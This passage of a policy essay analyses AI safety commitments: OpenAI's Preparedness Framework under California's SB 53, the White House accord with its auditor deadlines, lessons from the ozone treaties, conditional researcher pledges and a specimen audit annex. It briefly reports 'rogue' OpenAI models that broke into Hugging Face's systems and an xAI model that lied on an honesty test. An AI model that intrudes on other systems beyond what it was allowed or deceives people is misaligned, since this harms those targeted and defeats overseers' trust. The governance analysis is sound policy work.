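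OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

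In court, the ambiguity might help OpenAI show that it had made its statements about compliance in good faith. It might help less in showing that the company had complied, since a judge could decide that without deferring to OpenAI's reading. In contract cases, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, but no court is known to have decided whether this rule applies to a safety framework. The Attorney General would also have to prove that OpenAI had used the model internally on a large scale without adequate safeguards.

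The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December it had not announced any finding on the Midas Project's complaint.

### Did a model reach "Critical"?

After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, critics asked whether the two OpenAI models involved had reached "Critical", the framework's highest cyber level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. The framework gives two ways for a model to get there without human help:

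- **Finding flaws:** it can discover and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems.
- **Planning attacks:** it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a plain reading put the models at Critical. But Johnston also saw room for dispute, because the flaws the models exploited may not have covered "all severity levels". The word "many" is another obstacle to that rating, since breaking into one company doesn't show that a model could break into many.

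Planning attacks is enough by itself, and neither obstacle applies to it. The critics have a stronger case here because the framework lists attacks that use previously unknown flaws as an example of novel operations, and the models had used such a flaw. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was not a well-defended target or that the strategy was not really new, since the framework defines neither term.

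OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the two models in the breach were Critical, but its announcements imply that it rated both below that level. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had rated its earlier models at High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the unreleased Astra as the company's first Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the other model in the breach was not Astra.

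The promise to halt was also weaker than it sounded, because a company could specify safeguards in a few days and resume work before building them. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI partly closed this loophole by promising that safeguards would sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but its own leaders decide whether the safeguards meet that standard.

### Does liability reward vaguer promises?

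A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. SB 53 lets the Attorney General penalize a company for an action that breaks its own strict rule, while a rival with a looser rule can legally take the same action. The law on puffery adds to this incentive because a company can reduce its risk of being sued for deception by replacing a specific claim with a general one.

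The best evidence for this effect is that companies now separate their legal documents from their voluntary ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for the California and EU rules (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

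This separation may not work in court. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a voluntary policy could also fit the definition. Its ban on misleading statements also covers a company's claims about managing catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in.

The timing suggests that liability didn't cause most of the vagueness. OpenAI published the disputed version of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. A critic had already called the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after SB 53 took effect, but the reasons it gave had little to do with liability.

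The penalties may also be too small to explain much. Gallagher puts Anthropic's sales in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. Embarrassment, investor lawsuits and the much larger EU fines probably matter more to its lawyers.

A precise promise can be easy to escape if no law enforces it. In August 2025, xAI committed in its framework not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model's rate was 49%, just inside the limit. SB 53 could help in such a case because the Attorney General could ask a court to decide whether the coding exception existed.

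Liability may push companies toward narrower promises more than vaguer ones. A vague clause is risky for a company if a court might read it broadly. OpenAI responded to the February dispute by promising clearer wording that would limit the misalignment safeguards to models with long-range autonomy. The clause would then be more precise and easier to enforce, but would cover fewer models.

### Setting a minimum by law

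SB 53 does little to dictate what a framework must contain, though such requirements are the usual answer to the worry about weaker promises. A company has to discuss risk thresholds, but it could satisfy much of the law with a weak threshold described in general terms. Johnston complained about "how low the floor SB 53 sets", because companies can adopt a plan of their choice and change it as needed.

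Some evidence suggests that a higher minimum affects what companies write. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework, arguing that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Its 2026 governance document, written partly for the EU Code, covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI probably returned to the subject because of the Code's list of risks, although the two categories are not identical and a company can discuss a risk without doing much about it.

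Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 benefits from not being prescriptive, because the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical rules but doubts that companies should write their own. In US financial accounting, a private board of experts sets the standards, and a federal regulator oversees the board. AI has no body with equivalent authority.

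Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported in August that OpenAI also wanted lawmakers to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". A common legal minimum can suit a company that already meets it, because its rivals would have to bear the same costs.

Lawmakers could also let developers choose their own thresholds but require them to state details for each one, such as the test used, the safeguard triggered, any exceptions and the person who decides. OpenAI would then have had to state before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex whether misalignment safeguards depended on autonomy, and how it would measure autonomy. It could still have chosen a weak test, so such a rule would make promises easier to enforce but would not necessarily make models safer.

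## Adding dates and auditors after the signing

Drafters could try to get both wide support and precision by writing a short text first and adding detail after the parties sign. This works only if the signers later agree to the stricter terms. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a current test. Six companies signed a single page with no dates and accepted a list of deadlines nine weeks later.

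### The one-page accord

The accord has two names in circulation. President Trump posted it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. By Mascellino's summary, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
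2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from everyone else.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Until those standards exist, the accord specifies who checks whom but not what counts as passing. A company with lax controls could therefore pass all four layers as long as the controls work as designed.

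Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signers as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for SpaceX's xAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the longer Seoul pledge in 2024, so a short text doesn't guarantee more signers than a long one.

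Zuckerberg seems to have been the main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg sat next to the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, at that dinner, then talked to Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests and, according to two of Politico's sources, helped administration officials shape the text.

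One of the companies covered by the accord therefore wrote the first draft, and its rivals had only days to consider it. Zuckerberg called the result "an accord that the whole industry could come to". It probably helped that, as Rugaber and colleagues point out, the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

The signers set no penalties. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said existing security laws would punish companies for neglect. Safety advocates answered that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Democratic congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than the company's leaders.

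Think tanks also disagreed about the accord. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, written for Brookings, objects that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered. Wheeler describes the September text accurately. Whether Londono is right depends more on what the companies add to it, and the signers gave different impressions of how much that would be. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggested that the work was already done.

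### The December deadlines

The administration set up a task force to carry out the accord. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC would lead it. The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December it met the six companies, and that evening the White House published five dated commitments on X. The first two columns below follow Stan's list.

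| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names a team | Its size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names one | Nearly everything about the audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the announcement exists | What is in it, and whether to change it later |
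| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them | What counts as the minimum |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance | Little, unless the company announces it | Whether to hold the meeting at all |

The December list mainly closes one of the eight kinds of loophole common in AI pledges, the missing date. Its dates cover only getting started, and none requires an auditor to finish. The last row also keeps a discretionary qualifier, so a company that aims to hold a meeting and fails has still done what it promised.

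The dates are in a slightly odd order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee could then meet on 31 January to review compliance with standards written that week, before the auditor has reported anything.

Four gaps in the auditor's role matter most:

- **Scope.** An auditor could check only that a control exists. Anthropic's filter for dangerous requests would have passed such an audit throughout the eleven months when it had a gap.
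- **Independence.** The September text calls for an "independent" auditor, but neither list defines the word. The company apparently chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again.
- **Completion.** A company can hire an auditor on 31 December and release several models before the first audit ends.
- **Publication.** The board committee receives the auditor's report, but the public may never see it. Without publication, outsiders can check that an auditor exists but not what the auditor found.

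In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a technology auditor argues for tighter rules on the grounds that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The writer has a commercial interest in this, but the argument is sound. If a thorough audit takes six months and a superficial one takes two weeks, and both satisfy the accord, a company in a hurry will prefer the superficial one. According to The News International, California passed a law on audit standards in September, so companies could borrow its definitions.

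Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a December deadline carries no penalty either. The FTC chairman's role in the task force might eventually matter, because the FTC can act against deceptive claims. A company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor would be taking a real legal risk, but one that missed the date and admitted it probably would not.

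All six companies accepted the dates, so the accord has not lost any signers over the added detail so far. Signing in September may have made it harder for them to refuse in December, because leaving would have made headlines, while Microsoft and Amazon drew much less attention by never joining. But forming a team and hiring an auditor cost far less than delaying a model, which nobody has yet asked the signers to do.

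### The ozone treaties

The best-known success of this approach is the protection of the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. By the early 1980s, many scientists thought that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the layer. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, in which they agreed to take "appropriate measures" and cooperate on research, but not to cut CFCs.

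Governments had tried to agree on controls, but the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity. Each side favored roughly what it had already done at home, which would have cost it the least. The general text let them agree on the aim while they kept arguing about the method.

Thirty months later, in September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which was far more precise. A developed country that used 100 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could use no more than 100 tonnes a year from mid-1989, 80 from mid-1993 and 50 from mid-1998. Developing countries with low CFC use had an extra ten years. Every party had to report its production, imports and exports annually.

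The protocol also made it costly to stay out. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later to restrict trade with those countries in products containing CFCs. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these measures did much to make participation nearly universal, because each country that joined shrank the market left for those outside.

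Finally, the Montreal Protocol provided for revision. From 1990 the parties had to review the limits at least every four years, with advice from expert panels. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption could tighten the cuts for all parties, even those that had voted no. The 50% cut would take effect automatically unless a two-thirds majority stopped it. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase CFCs out by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries moved the date to 1996. No party could loosen its own limits and remain in good standing, whereas Anthropic could unilaterally drop its promise to pause.

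### What the ozone talks had that the accord lacks

Precise terms depended on more than the Vienna text. The conference had asked the United Nations Environment Programme to restart talks on CFCs and aim for a protocol by 1987. In May 1985, two months after Vienna, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. American producers expected regulation at home and wanted foreign rivals to face the same limits. DuPont, the largest of them, declared its support for international limits in 1986.

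| Condition | Ozone | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| A planned next step | Talks aimed at a protocol by 1987 | Regular meetings and a task force, but no date for binding terms |
| Something to measure | Tonnes of a few gases | No agreed measure of how dangerous a model is |
| Alarming evidence | The ozone hole | Models that broke into other companies' systems |
| Industry support | Producers wanted rivals bound, and expected to sell substitutes | Some companies want common rules, but a slower developer has no substitute to sell |
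| A cost for staying out | Trade restrictions | None |
| Scheduled revision | At least every four years | None announced |
| A government pushing for limits | The United States, among others | President Trump opposes new federal rules |

The accord has alarming evidence and only a handful of producers, two conditions that also helped the ozone negotiators in Montreal. Its task force added dates in nine weeks, much faster than those negotiators did, but the dates are far less demanding than a 50% cut.

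Measurement is probably the hardest of these to fix. A tonne of CFC-12 does about the same damage wherever it comes from, so negotiators could bargain over a number. AI companies could agree on numbers too, such as how many days of access an auditor gets or what share of releases have a published test, but neither measures how dangerous a system is.

Penalizing developers that stay out would be easier. For example, the US government could buy AI services only from developers that meet the accord's terms. That would give Microsoft and Amazon, which sell a great deal to the government, a strong reason to join. But Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Johnson described consensus in Congress as "elusive". The signers accepted that it "may make sense" to turn their steps into law over time, which is much weaker than asking for a protocol by a particular year.

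The recombinant DNA scientists also moved from a short letter to detailed guidelines within two years, but two successes are too few to establish a general rule. Governments used the same method on climate change, agreeing to a general convention in 1992 and to numerical targets for developed countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada later withdrew. The climate negotiators had a schedule, good measurements and regular meetings, but they set no penalties for countries that stayed out, and cutting fossil fuels was much more expensive than replacing CFCs. This comparison suggests that planning the next step isn't enough when that step is expensive.

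### Pledges that wait for others

The Montreal negotiators also used a conditional pledge, which binds those who make it only once enough others have joined. The protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. A country could therefore ratify early without having to cut alone. Without the consumption requirement, eleven small countries could have brought the protocol into force while the large producers stayed out.

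AI developers could do something similar by promising to meet a standard once companies with, say, 80% of frontier computing power have accepted it. They would need an outsider to estimate that share, and lawyers to check that competitors could agree to slow down without breaking antitrust law.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online proposal, applies the idea to individuals. Researchers would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each of the leading companies made the same promise. The writer leaves both numbers open and suggests seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Participants could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research.

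A website would check that each person really worked at one of the companies and keep the names secret until every company reached N. Until then it would publish only the totals, with the companies' names disguised. Researchers could see the numbers approach the trigger and make plans. The proposal's writer thinks the totals would be informative even if the stoppage never happened, because offering to give up work is stronger evidence of concern than signing a letter. That seems right, although a promise that looks unlikely to take effect is a smaller sacrifice than it appears.

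The requirement that all seven companies reach N is demanding. If each had an 80% chance, independently of the others, all seven would succeed only about 21% of the time. Requiring only five of the seven would raise this to about 85%, but two companies might then carry on at full speed, which the condition is meant to prevent. All these figures are invented, and in reality the chances are not independent, since success at one company would encourage people at the next.

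The practical obstacles are considerable:

- **Checking identities.** The website has to confirm where people work without alerting their employers, and the writer knows of no way to verify a work email address without some risk. A leak before the trigger would expose people who were not yet committed to anything.
- **Jobs and visas.** Participants could lose their jobs. Those on H-1B visas, which depend on an employer, would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor.
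- **Chinese researchers.** They might face consequences from their government as well as their employer. Leaving them out would make the pledge safer, but might put off Western researchers who worry about Chinese competition.
- **Withdrawals.** The writer would let people revoke a pledge if their circumstances change. Some might do so just as the total approached N, so the website would probably need to close withdrawals at some point before the trigger.
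- **Replaceable researchers.** One commenter suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on people. The writer replied that companies are generally thought to need their researchers still, but that this may not last.

The pledge defines exactly what triggers the stoppage but leaves unclear which work must stop. A researcher who makes training cheaper might call that efficiency work, while colleagues would call it advancing AI. The proposal does not provide a judge, so those colleagues would have to decide whether the researcher had broken the pledge. They could at least see who had promised to take part, because the names become public once the stoppage begins.

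### A specimen promise and annex

Wang and colleagues suggested pairing a short text with a detailed appendix. The following specimen does this for the accord's outside auditor. The public promise is one sentence:

*We will not put a new frontier model to use until an outside auditor has tested it and published a verdict.*

The numbers in the annex are only illustrations.

| Element | Annex text |
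|---|---|
| Actor | Each signing company. Its chief executive signs a statement of compliance for every model. |
| Trigger | The first use of a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, either by anyone outside the company except the auditor, or by its own staff for anything except testing. |
| Date | These terms cover models whose training ends after 1 March 2027. The company gives the auditor full access at least 45 days before first use. The auditor publishes a verdict within 40 days of getting access. |
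| Evidence | The model, all safety test results, and records of how the safeguards performed. The published verdict may omit only details that would help an attacker, and must list the kinds of detail omitted. |
| Judge | An auditor drawn by lot from a panel that a federal agency has approved. The auditor does no other work for the company for two years. An arbitrator settles disputes about these terms within 30 days. |
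| Consequence | The company stops using the model until the verdict is public. Meanwhile it pays all revenue from the model, or $5 million a day if that is more, into a fund for safety testing. Any signer may take a breach to the arbitrator. |
| Amendment | The company gives 90 days' public notice of any change. A change that weakens these terms does not apply to models already in training. The arbitrator decides which changes weaken them. These rules also cover changes to this row. |

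The signers would have to put the annex in a contract with each other, or the arbitrator would have no power over them. They might also be reluctant to bring cases against one another, so it would help to let an outside group bring cases too, as the Bangladesh Accord did with unions.

The specimen would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because its trigger exempts a company's own testing. It would also let a company go ahead with a release after a damning verdict, as long as the auditor had published it. Changing "published a verdict" to "approved it" would close the second gap, but it would give the auditor a veto over releases, and some companies would probably refuse to sign.

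Companies that are not ready for the annex could sign the sentence first. To avoid relying on their goodwill later, they could add a second sentence that sets a deadline for adopting an annex, and agree that any company that misses it will be removed from the public list of signers.
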